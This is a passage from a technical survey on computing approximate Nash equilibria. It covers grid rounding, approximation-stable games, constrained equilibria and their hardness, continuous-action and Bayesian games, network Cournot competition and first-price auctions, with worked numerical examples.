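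The list also rules out places where an exact equilibrium could be. With two actions per player, rounding moves each probability by at most 1/(2s), so a region with no passing point within that distance contains no exact equilibrium. But the number of passing points is a poor guide to the number of exact equilibria. The café game has six passing points at s = 5 and ε = 0.1 but only one exact equilibrium, while other games have infinitely many exact equilibria that round to a few grid points.

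### Passing points far from every equilibrium

Ortiz warns that a grid point that passes the test may have no exact equilibrium nearby. For example, suppose two shops each choose a high or low price, with these payoffs (shop 1's first).

| | Shop 2 high | Shop 2 low |
|---|---|---|
| Shop 1 high | 0.9, 0.9 | 0, 1 |
| Shop 1 low | 1, 0 | 0.3, 0.3 |

The low price always earns at least 0.1 more than the high price, so the only exact equilibrium is for both shops to choose the low price. If the shops choose the high price with probabilities p and q, their regrets are p(0.3 − 0.2q) and q(0.3 − 0.2p). For ε = 0.1, the rounding theorem requires s = 10, and 21 of the 121 profiles on this grid pass. In 20 of them, neither shop chooses the high price with probability above 0.5. In the remaining profile, both shops always choose the high price, which is as far from the exact equilibrium as possible.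 Each shop's regret is then exactly 0.1, and the profile also passes the stricter test for well-supported equilibria.

A smaller ε removes the false match in this game. At ε = 0.05, no approximate equilibrium has p or q above about 0.19. In any fixed game, the approximate equilibria approach the exact ones as ε shrinks to zero, but ε may have to be extremely small before they are close.

A four-player game shows why. The first two players play matching pennies, so each shows heads with probability 1/2. The other two are a player P and a checker. The checker bets either that both of the first two players will show heads or that P will, and receives 1 if the bet wins. P receives 1 for showing heads when the checker bets on the first two players, or for showing tails when the checker bets on P. If P's probability of heads were below 1/4, the checker would always bet on the first two players,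 and P would always show heads. If it were above 1/4, the checker would always bet on P, and P would always show tails. So in every exact equilibrium, P shows heads with probability exactly 1/4.

Two such players, each with a separate checker, can replace the original pair and produce a probability of 1/16. Each further level squares the probability, so after ten levels it is 2^(−1024), or about 6 × 10^(−309). Now add a player who affects nobody and chooses between A, which gives a payoff of 1 if a tenth-level player shows heads, and B, which always gives 0. In every exact equilibrium this player always chooses A, but always choosing B has a regret of only 2^(−1024). The game has only 41 players with two actions each, and each player's payoff depends on at most three others.

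Etessami and Yannakakis (2010) proved in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points* that three players are enough for an ε-equilibrium to be at a distance of almost 1 from the only exact equilibrium, even when ε is doubly exponentially small in the size of the game. Writing such an ε in binary takes exponentially many digits. In two-player games, for any distance δ, there is an ε with only polynomially many digits such that every ε-equilibrium is within δ of an exact one. Repeated squaring is not possible in these games because each player has only one opponent, so payoffs never multiply two opponents' probabilities.

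Approximating an exact equilibrium is thus a different problem from finding an ε-equilibrium. Etessami and Yannakakis proved that, for three players, estimating even one equilibrium probability to within a constant error below 1/2 is at least as hard as the square-root sum problem. That problem asks whether a sum of square roots of whole numbers is at most a given whole number. When they wrote, researchers had been trying since the 1970s to show that this problem is in NP. According to *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008), the three-player problem is complete for FIXP, a class of fixed-point problems defined by algebraic formulas.

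### Games in which all passing points are close

*On Nash-Equilibria of Approximation-Stable Games* (Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues) studies two-player games in which false matches can't occur. A game is (ε, Δ)-approximation stable if a single exact equilibrium is within distance Δ of every ε-equilibrium. The distance between two profiles is the larger of the two players' total variation distances. The shop game is stable with Δ of about 0.19 at ε = 0.05, but only with Δ = 1 at ε = 0.1. Matching pennies is stable with Δ only slightly above ε, about 0.12 at ε = 0.1, and rock, paper, scissors is stable with Δ = 4ε for ε up to 1/6.

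If some player leaves an action unused in the equilibrium, Δ is at least ε, because moving probability ε onto that action produces a profile at distance ε in which neither player's regret exceeds ε.

When players have few actions, a grid search can check whether a game is stable. Rounding any ε-equilibrium of a two-player game to the grid moves each strategy by at most m/(4s) and raises each player's regret by at most 3m/(4s). In the shop game with s = 100, regret rises by at most 0.015, so every 0.05-equilibrium rounds to a grid point that is a 0.065-equilibrium. All grid points that are 0.065-equilibria have p and q of at most 0.26. Rounding changes p and q by at most 0.005 each, so no 0.05-equilibrium has either above 0.265.

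Stability also reduces the number of actions that players need. Suppose player 1's equilibrium strategy were spread thinly over many actions. Splitting those actions at random into two groups usually gives groups against which each of player 2's actions earns nearly the same. Player 1 could then move probability Δ from one group to the other without giving player 2 a regret of ε, and would still use only best responses. This would create an ε-equilibrium at distance Δ, which Awasthi and colleagues show to be impossible in a stable game. Most of the probability must therefore be on a few actions, and sampling can approximate the rest. The resulting search takes

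m^(O((Δ/ε)²·log(1 + 1/Δ)·log m))

time. With Δ = 0.1, the exponent is about 0.024 times that of the general sampling search, ignoring constants. If Δ is at most 2ε − 6ε², supports of order 1/ε are enough for an error of order ε, so the search takes polynomial time for fixed ε.

Awasthi and colleagues also show the limits of this improvement by constructing games, stable for ε = Δ²/32, in which every ε-equilibrium needs supports of at least (1 − Δ)·log₂ m actions. *Approximate Nash Equilibria under Stability Conditions* (Balcan and Braverman, 2010) gives faster approximation algorithms for games whose equilibria move little when the payoffs change slightly.

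### Choosing among the passing points

Finding the exact equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard even for two players, as Gilboa and Zemel proved in 1989. The same is true of finding the equilibrium with the highest payoff for a chosen player or the highest minimum payoff. Kearns and colleagues state without proof that adding entries to the tables of TreeNash allows any of these to be approximately maximised in the same time.

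To maximise the total payoff, the algorithm stores, next to each 1 in a table, the highest total that the player and everyone further out can earn with those strategies. For each witness, it adds the player's own payoff to the numbers stored for the outer neighbours, and keeps the witness with the largest sum. To maximise the minimum payoff, it takes the smallest of these numbers instead of their sum. To favour one player, it counts only that player's payoff.

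In the café game, Ben's entry for c = 0.4 and b = 0.6 has three witnesses, a = 0.6, 0.8 and 1. They give Ann and Ben combined payoffs of 1.01, 1.06 and 1.11, so the algorithm keeps a = 1. It then adds Cass's payoff at the root to find the best choice for each goal.

| Goal | Profile (a, b, c) | Value | Value in the exact equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total payoff | (1, 0.8, 0.6) | 1.66 | 1.5 |
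| Highest payoff for Cass | (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | 0.36 | 0.3 |
| Highest minimum payoff | (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | 0.36 | 0.3 |

With s = md/(2ε), rounding an exact equilibrium changes each action's payoff by at most ε/2, so each player's payoff stays within ε/2 of its equilibrium value. A search that maximises one player's payoff, or the minimum payoff, therefore returns an ε-equilibrium in which that payoff is no more than ε/2 below the best in any exact equilibrium. If the search maximises the total payoff of n players, the total may be up to nε/2 below the best.

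The guarantee limits only how far the value found can fall below that of the best exact equilibrium, and the value found may be far above it. In the shop game with ε = 0.1, the search returns high prices, for a total of 1.8, although the only exact equilibrium has a total of 0.6. The value found plus the possible shortfall is therefore only an upper limit on the best exact value. This is also why an efficient search on trees does not solve the NP-hard exact problem.

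### Extra conditions in polymatrix games

Deligkas and colleagues proved that nine questions about approximate equilibria of polymatrix games are NP-complete, even when each player has at most three neighbours and the graph is planar and bipartite.

| Is there an approximate equilibrium in which... | Actions per player |
|---|---|
| the total payoff is at least u? | 3 |
| the total payoff is at most u? | 4 |
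| some player's payoff is at most u? | 4 |
| player 1 uses only certain actions? | 4 |
| some player's strategy differs by at least δ from that in another such equilibrium? | 4 |
| player 1 gives no action a probability above p? | 7 |
| the players' supports have a total size of at least k? | 7 |
| every player uses at least k actions? | 7 |
| player 1 uses at least k actions? | 7 |

The proofs start from a logic puzzle in which each clause has three variables and exactly one of them must be true. Each variable becomes a player who chooses True or False. Each clause becomes a player who picks one of its three variables. The clause player gains 1 if that variable is true and loses 1 for each of the other two that is true. A clause player can earn 1 only if exactly one of the three is true, and variable players never earn more than 0, so the total payoff can equal the number of clauses only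 if the puzzle has a solution.

This argument applies to every profile, not just equilibria, so the first question is hard for every ε from 0 to 1. The proof only covers reaching the highest total exactly, so it does not rule out a fast algorithm that may fall slightly short.

For the other eight questions, which concern well-supported equilibria with ε strictly between 0 and 1, Deligkas and colleagues add an action called Out that always gives a clause player a payoff of 1. If the players follow a solution of the puzzle, each earns 1 − ε, the minimum for a well-supported ε-equilibrium. If there is no solution, some clause player would otherwise earn less than 1 − ε and therefore chooses Out. Out then becomes the only acceptable action for the neighbouring players, then for their neighbours, and so on through the whole graph.

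In these games, the only exact equilibrium is for everyone to choose Out, whether or not the puzzle has a solution. So it is also NP-hard to decide whether a polymatrix game has a well-supported ε-equilibrium far from every exact equilibrium. Deligkas and colleagues leave open whether the eight questions are also hard for ordinary ε-equilibria, but they expect them to be hard when ε is below some constant.

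On graphs of small treewidth, the dynamic program can handle many such conditions for ordinary ε-equilibria. It adds one number to each candidate, such as the total payoff so far, and keeps only the best candidate among those with the same strategies and recorded payoffs. The program must be able to update this number when it drops a player and combine the numbers from separate branches. Discarding the other candidates is safe if a better value for one part never makes the whole worse, as is true of sums and minima. The method covers conditions on total and minimum payoffs, support sizes and the largest probability that a player gives to any action.

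The result is a 1.5ε-equilibrium whose value is at least that of every k-uniform ε/4-equilibrium. The printed theorem omits "k-uniform", but the proof compares the result only with k-uniform equilibria. If the value is a linear function of the payoffs, it is also at most O(ε) below that of any ε/8-equilibrium, k-uniform or not. When the value is the sum of n payoffs, the constant in O(ε) grows with n. The rounding grid of resolution 2m/ε would instead allow a simple comparison with exact equilibria, because each exact equilibrium has a neighbour on that grid that is an ε/4-equilibrium and changes each player's payoff by at most ε/8.

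### Conditions written as formulas

Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues (2018), in *Approximating the Existential Theory of the Reals*, give one sampling theorem that covers a wide range of conditions. The existential theory of the reals is the set of true statements that some real numbers satisfy a given combination of polynomial equations and inequalities, such as "there is an x with x² = 2". The claim that a game has a constrained equilibrium can be written in this form, where the unknowns are the players' probabilities and the inequalities require that no action earns more than the player's current payoff and that the extra conditions hold. For many conditions, deciding whether a game with three or more players has such an exact equilibrium is as hard as deciding any statement of this form.

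The approximate version relaxes every inequality by ε. This doesn't help if the unknowns can be arbitrarily large, because a formula can use repeated squaring to build a very large number and multiply any violation by it. Probabilities are bounded, so sampling shows that if the exact formula has a solution, the relaxed one has a k-uniform solution, where k is polynomial in the number of players, the degree of the polynomials and 1/ε, but only logarithmic in the number of inequalities.

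The proof needs an extra step for polynomials that multiply a player's probabilities by one another, because using the same sample twice breaks independence. The extra step is to draw r separate samples of the strategy and average them. The product of two copies of this average is an average over r² pairs of samples, and only r of those pairs use the same sample twice. With r = 20, this is 5% of the pairs, too few to cause a large error.

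For games in which each player has m actions, the theorem gives a QPTAS under these conditions:

- The number of inequalities is at most polynomial in m, and they may be joined by "and" and "or".
- The number of players, the degree, the coefficients and the number of separate payoff-table terms in each inequality are at most powers of log m.

The algorithm either finds an approximate equilibrium that meets every condition to within ε or shows that no exact equilibrium meets them all exactly. A condition can require, for example, that player 1 earn at least 0.4 or player 2 at least 0.6, that the product of their payoffs exceed some value, or that two equilibria differ by at least 0.5 in some probability. The algorithm is of little use for conditions on supports, because relaxing "this action has positive probability" by ε gives "its probability is above −ε", which is always true.

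This generality makes k much larger. For two players with 100 actions each, ε = 0.1 and a condition on the total payoff, the formula gives k of about 7 × 10^11, whereas the sampling argument for two-player games needs about 1,060 draws to guarantee an ε-equilibrium. The limit on the number of players also excludes large polymatrix games with few actions.

### Lower bounds for the best approximate equilibrium

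For two players with many actions, the sampling search finds an approximate equilibrium with nearly the best total payoff in quasi-polynomial time. Several results suggest that this can't be improved to polynomial time.

Hazan and Krauthgamer (2011), in *How hard is it to approximate the best Nash equilibrium?*, start from the hidden clique problem. A coin flip decides whether each pair of vertices in a graph is joined, and then every pair within a small, secretly chosen set is joined too. The task is to find this set, whose size is of order log m for a graph with m vertices. Trying every set of that size takes quasi-polynomial time, and they assume that no polynomial-time algorithm succeeds. In their game, each player can choose a vertex, and both earn 1 if the two vertices are the same or joined. Other actions punish players who concentrate on too few vertices. An approximate equilibrium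 with a nearly maximal total payoff can then be used to find a dense group of vertices, and from that the hidden set.

Austrin, Braverman and Chlamtáč (2013) extended this hardness result to every constant ε below 1/2 and to other conditions, such as small supports. At ε = 1/2, a simple polynomial-time algorithm matches the best total payoff. Without any condition on the payoff, Li and Li's (2026) polynomial-time algorithm reaches an ε of about 0.31, so requiring a high total payoff makes the problem strictly harder under the same hardness assumption.

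Braverman, Ko and Weinstein (2015) replaced the hidden clique assumption about random graphs with the exponential-time hypothesis, a worst-case assumption. They showed that, under this hypothesis, there is a constant ε for which finding an ε-equilibrium with nearly maximal total payoff takes about m^(log m) time. Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani (2016) extended the lower bound to every ε below 1/8 and to a range of other conditions on the equilibrium.

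| Result for two players | Errors | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Hazan and Krauthgamer | Some constant | Hidden cliques are hard to find |
| Austrin and colleagues | Any constant below 1/2 | Hidden cliques are hard to find |
| Braverman, Ko and Weinstein | Some constant | Exponential-time hypothesis |
| Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani | Any constant below 1/8 | Exponential-time hypothesis |

The last two results need another assumption because the 3-SAT algorithms released by OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 refuted the exponential-time hypothesis. The reduction by Braverman, Ko and Weinstein still rules out polynomial time under the weaker assumption that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with v variables in roughly 2^(√v) time, and the two released algorithms are far slower than that. The hidden clique results do not rely on the hypothesis, and the hardness results for polymatrix games assume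 only that P ≠ NP.

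## What changes when the actions themselves are continuous?

A firm can charge any price or produce any quantity, and a bidder can offer any sum. An algorithm can replace each range with a list of evenly spaced actions and solve the resulting finite game. If the original game is finite, a player always has a best deviation among the listed actions. With a continuous range, the best price or quantity may lie between two listed ones, so an ε-equilibrium of the discrete game has an extra error in the original game. This error is small if payoffs change gradually with the player's own action. If payoffs jump, as in auctions, bounding the error needs a separate argument.

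### Deviations between grid points

Suppose that each player chooses a number from an interval, and that moving this number by one unit changes the player's payoff by at most L, whatever the others do. Let h be the spacing of the listed actions, and take any ε-equilibrium of the discrete game, possibly a mixed one. Every deviation x is within h/2 of some listed action x′, so x earns at most Lh/2 more than x′. Switching to x′ gains at most ε. The regret in the continuous game is therefore at most

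ε + Lh/2.

The argument holds the other players' actions fixed, so it needs no limit on how much changes in those actions affect payoffs. It also doesn't assume that the continuous game has an equilibrium, because Nash's theorem guarantees one for the discrete game. *Separable and Low-Rank Continuous Games* (2007) uses a similar bound to turn equilibria of a sampled game into approximate equilibria of the original.

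Consider two firms that each produce a quantity between 0 and 0.5 at no cost. The price is 1 − q₁ − q₂, so firm 1 earns q₁(1 − q₁ − q₂). The derivative of this profit with respect to q₁ is 1 − 2q₁ − q₂, which lies between −0.5 and 1, so L = 1. In the exact equilibrium, both firms produce 1/3.

With h = 0.1, both firms producing 0.3 is an exact equilibrium of the discrete game. Each earns 0.12 and would earn the same by producing 0.4. In the continuous game, the best reply to 0.3 is 0.35, which earns 0.1225, so the regret is 0.0025, compared with the general bound of 0.05.

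The general bound is loose here because profit is nearly flat around its maximum. A firm that misses its best quantity by t loses t², so the regret is at most h²/4 = 0.0025. Guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.001 takes 251 quantities under the general bound and nine under the quadratic one. A payoff with a sharp peak midway between two listed actions can reach the general bound.

A search for pure equilibria must also allow for rounding. *Computing Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria in a Two-Party Policy Competition* (2025) sets h to at most ε/(4L) and accepts a regret of up to 3Lh against other grid points, which leaves at least Lh of the ε for deviations to points between them. If a party's payoff rises to a single peak and then falls, the algorithm finds the best grid reply quickly by repeatedly discarding a third of the interval.

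Finding a mixed equilibrium still requires solving the discrete game, which can have many actions. With actions between 0 and 1, L = 1 and ε = 0.1, splitting the error equally between discretising the actions and rounding the mixed strategies gives 11 actions per player and leaves 0.05 for the rounding. For two players, the rounding theorem then requires s = 110, or about 10^14 grid points per player. *Separable and Low-Rank Continuous Games* avoids much of this search when payoffs are sums of a few terms, each a product of functions of one player's action. A quantity called the rank then limits how many actions a player needs to mix over, however finely the actions are discretised. For two players and fixed ranks, trying every set of actions within that limit takes time polynomial in 1/ε.

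### Equilibria that no computer can find

Glicksberg proved that an exact mixed equilibrium always exists when payoffs are continuous and the ranges of actions are closed and bounded. Computing one can be impossible, even with a single player. *The Reverse Mathematics of Mixed Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Peng and Peng, 2026) gives an example in which the player chooses an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, and a given infinite binary tree determines the payoff. For each m, the player loses 2^(−m) if the first m digits do not form a branch of the tree. The best choice is an infinite path through the tree, but some trees that a computer can describe have no infinite path that a computer can generate. The first N digits of an infinite path, followed by zeros, still come within 2^(−N) of the best payoff.

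Peng and Peng prove that the existence of exact equilibria is equivalent to weak König's lemma, the principle that every infinite binary tree has an infinite path. Proving that approximate equilibria with finitely many actions and rational probabilities exist requires only weaker axioms, which roughly correspond to what a computer can construct.

### Strategies with many coordinates

An advertiser who divides a budget among 1,000 websites chooses 1,000 numbers, and trying evenly spaced values for each would give far too many combinations. *Lipschitz Continuity and Approximate Equilibria* (Deligkas, Fearnley and Spirakis, 2015) extends k-uniform sampling to such choices. Each player picks a point from a convex set with v corners. For the advertiser, each corner represents spending the whole budget on one site. Players don't randomise, and payoffs need not be linear, but they must be Lipschitz,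 which means that moving the whole profile by a distance t changes a payoff by at most λt. Distance is measured in a p-norm with p at least 2, and γ is the largest norm of any strategy.

By Barman's version of Carathéodory's theorem, some plain average of k corners comes close to any given point of the set, for a k that does not depend on v or the number of coordinates. If the game has an exact equilibrium, replacing each strategy with such an average gives an ε-equilibrium when

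k = 16nλ²pγ²/ε².

The printed existence theorem has n² in place of n because its proof adds up the players' movements. The algorithm uses n, which is also correct, since n movements of size t have a joint p-norm of at most t√n.

Checking a candidate is harder than in a finite game, because the best deviation can be any point of the set. Deligkas and colleagues search for it among averages of ℓ = 4λ²pγ²/ε² corners, which finds a payoff within ε of the best. Allowing for this error, the algorithm guarantees a 3ε-equilibrium in time

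O(n·v^(nk+ℓ)).

For fixed n, λ, p, γ and ε, this is polynomial in v, but the exponent is 13,600 for two players with λ = γ = 1, p = 2 and ε = 0.1. The result also does not give a faster method for finite two-player games, because λ can grow like √m when their mixed strategies are treated as points.

Some of these games have no exact equilibrium, such as one where a player wants to stand as close as possible to another, who wants to be as far away as possible. The algorithm either finds an approximate equilibrium or shows that no exact one exists.

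Off-grid deviations can matter even with finitely many actions. In a penalty game, players receive their usual expected payoffs minus a penalty that depends on their own mixed strategy, such as its distance from a habitual one. The best reply may then be a mixed strategy between grid points. For two players and Lipschitz penalties, k of order λ² log m/ε² is enough, which gives a quasi-polynomial search.

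### Private information

A player may have finitely many actions but a continuous private type, such as the cost of attending a party. A strategy then assigns an action to every type. Singh, Soni and Wellman (2004), in *Computing Approximate Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Tree-Games of Incomplete Information*, adapt TreeNash to such games. When there are finitely many types, they use a separate probability grid for each, so the running time is exponential in the number of types.

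For continuous types, the method assumes single crossing, meaning that as a player's type increases, a higher action can change from worse to better than a lower one, but not back. If the types are also independent and drawn from a continuous distribution, there is an equilibrium in which each player uses a threshold strategy, dividing their types into intervals and playing one action in each. A player with m actions needs only m − 1 thresholds, and the algorithm restricts these to a grid.

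Suppose two friends have costs drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Attending earns each of them 0.2, plus 0.5 if the other attends, minus their own cost, and staying home earns 0. In equilibrium, each attends if their own cost is below 0.4, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. On a grid of spacing 0.25, the nearest threshold is 0.5. If one friend uses it, the other's best threshold is 0.45, so also using 0.5 is a mistake only for costs between 0.45 and 0.5. The loss is at most 0.05 for any cost and averages 0.00125 over all costs.

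In general, moving a threshold changes a player's action only for the types it passes over. If no type has a probability density above ρ and payoffs lie between −1 and 1, Singh and colleagues show that a spacing below

ε/(4m(d+1)ρ)

leaves an ε-equilibrium near every exact threshold equilibrium. The search takes time polynomial in n and 1/ε for fixed m, d and ρ. Regret here is an average over the player's types, so a rare type may lose more than ε. Deviations between grid thresholds add no error if the search computes each player's best reply directly, by comparing the m actions at each type.

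In their example, seven people decide whether to attend a party, and costs are uniform from −1 to 1. With ε = 0.03, a spacing of 0.5 was enough to find two equilibria, and a spacing of 0.25 yielded three. For players with three neighbours, the formula would require a spacing below 0.002.

Huang and Zhu (2021) drop the single-crossing assumption in *Convergence of Bayesian Nash Equilibrium in Infinite Bayesian Games under Discretization*. They require payoffs and the distribution of types to be continuous, and prove that some sequence of equilibria of discretised games converges to an equilibrium of the original game. Their proof selects a convergent subsequence, which does not by itself determine how fine the discretisation must be.

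### Firms that compete in several markets

In network Cournot competition, each firm divides its output among the markets it can reach. The total supply to a market determines its price, and a firm's cost can depend on all its deliveries together. In a November 2026 paper, Hajiaghayi and Mahdavi find exactly where computing an equilibrium becomes hard. They assume that firms have limited capacity and convex quadratic costs, and that prices are polynomials that fall with total supply at a rate that never slows. Under these assumptions, a pure equilibrium always exists.

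The difficulty depends on how quickly the slope of the price curve can steepen, as measured by the ratio Q·p″(Q)/p′(Q), where Q is total supply and p(Q) is the price. This ratio is at most 2 for cubic prices, 4 for quartic and 6 for quintic.

| Firms per market | Largest ratio allowed | Highest degree with a fast algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3.33 | 3 |
| More than 4 | Between 2 and 3.33 | 3 |

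Below the limit, the game is monotone, meaning that if the firms change several quantities at once, the sum of each change times the resulting change in marginal profit is at most zero. A known algorithm for monotone problems then finds an ε-equilibrium in time polynomial in the input length and the number of digits of accuracy. One degree higher, the problem is PPAD-hard at a fixed error. The proof reproduces a polymatrix game using chains of markets that amplify one firm's influence on another while keeping the reverse influence small.

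The constants in the proof give a fixed error of 2^(−197,036), which is so small that the theorem does not rule out a fast method for errors large enough to matter to a firm.

If each firm's cost depends only on its total output, a second algorithm works for price functions of any degree. It sets a charge per unit sold for each firm, starting so high that no firm sells anything. It then repeatedly picks the firm with the largest gap between what it would produce at its current charge and what it would sell, and lowers that firm's charge until the gap has roughly halved. Rivals' gaps may grow, but by less in total than the chosen firm's gap shrinks, so the sum of all the gaps shrinks geometrically.

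Neither algorithm searches a grid. If ten firms each supplied three markets and chose one of 11 quantities for each market, the grid would contain about 1.7 × 10^31 profiles, and a spacing ten times finer would multiply that number by almost 10^29. Rounding to a grid appears only in the proof that a version of the problem belongs to PPAD, where it keeps the answer short enough to write down.

### Auctions and other payoffs that jump

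In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the winning bid. Suppose bidder 1 values the item at 1, bidder 2 values it at 0.5, and a coin flip settles ties. If bidder 2 bids 0.5, bidder 1 earns nothing with a bid of 0.499, an expected 0.25 with a bid of 0.5, and almost 0.5 with a slightly higher bid. Because bidder 1's payoff jumps at 0.5, no finite Lipschitz constant L can bound how fast it changes with the bid.

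Rounding an approximate equilibrium can therefore create a large regret. If the bids are 0.501 and 0.5, neither bidder can gain more than 0.001 by changing their bid. On a grid of spacing 0.01, the nearest profile has both bidding 0.5. Bidder 1 then earns 0.25 but could earn 0.49 by bidding 0.51, a regret of 0.24. A finer grid does not help, because bidder 1's winning margin can always be smaller than half the spacing.

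The equilibria of the discrete game also depend on the rule for ties. If bidder 1 wins every tie, both bidding 0.5 is an exact equilibrium on any grid that includes 0.5. With a coin flip, the same profile has a regret that approaches 0.25 as the spacing shrinks. Solving the discrete game with the first rule and applying the answer to an auction with the second would therefore produce an error that no grid could remove. *On the Uniqueness of Bayesian Coarse Correlated Equilibria* (2024) gives more extreme cases. Everyone making the highest allowed bid is an equilibrium if nobody wins a tie, and everyone bidding zero is an equilibrium if everyone who ties wins.

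If the tie rule stays the same, however, an ε-equilibrium of the discrete auction is still an approximate equilibrium when bidders may choose any amount. Suppose the rivals bid on the grid and a bidder deviates to an amount between neighbouring grid bids b and b + h. Bidding b + h instead would win at least as often and cost at most h more. If b + h exceeds the bidder's value, the deviation earns less than h, while bidding zero never loses money. The bidder's regret is therefore at most ε + h, even though payoffs are discontinuous. *Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (2025) also notes that strategies restricted to a dense set of bids can form an approximate equilibrium of an auction with continuous bids.

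Strategies with small regret may not resemble those of the continuous auction. Rasooly and Gavidia-Calderon (2020), in *The importance of being discrete*, studied auctions in which bidders have private values, values and bids come from the same evenly spaced list, all values are equally likely and nobody wins a tie. With two bidders, each bids half their value, rounded up or down, which approaches the continuous equilibrium as the spacing shrinks. With three bidders, the continuous equilibrium is to bid two thirds of one's value, but the discrete auction has no symmetric pure equilibrium once the highest value is at least four steps above zero. However, they found by computation that some three-bidder auctions have asymmetric pure equilibria close to the continuous one.
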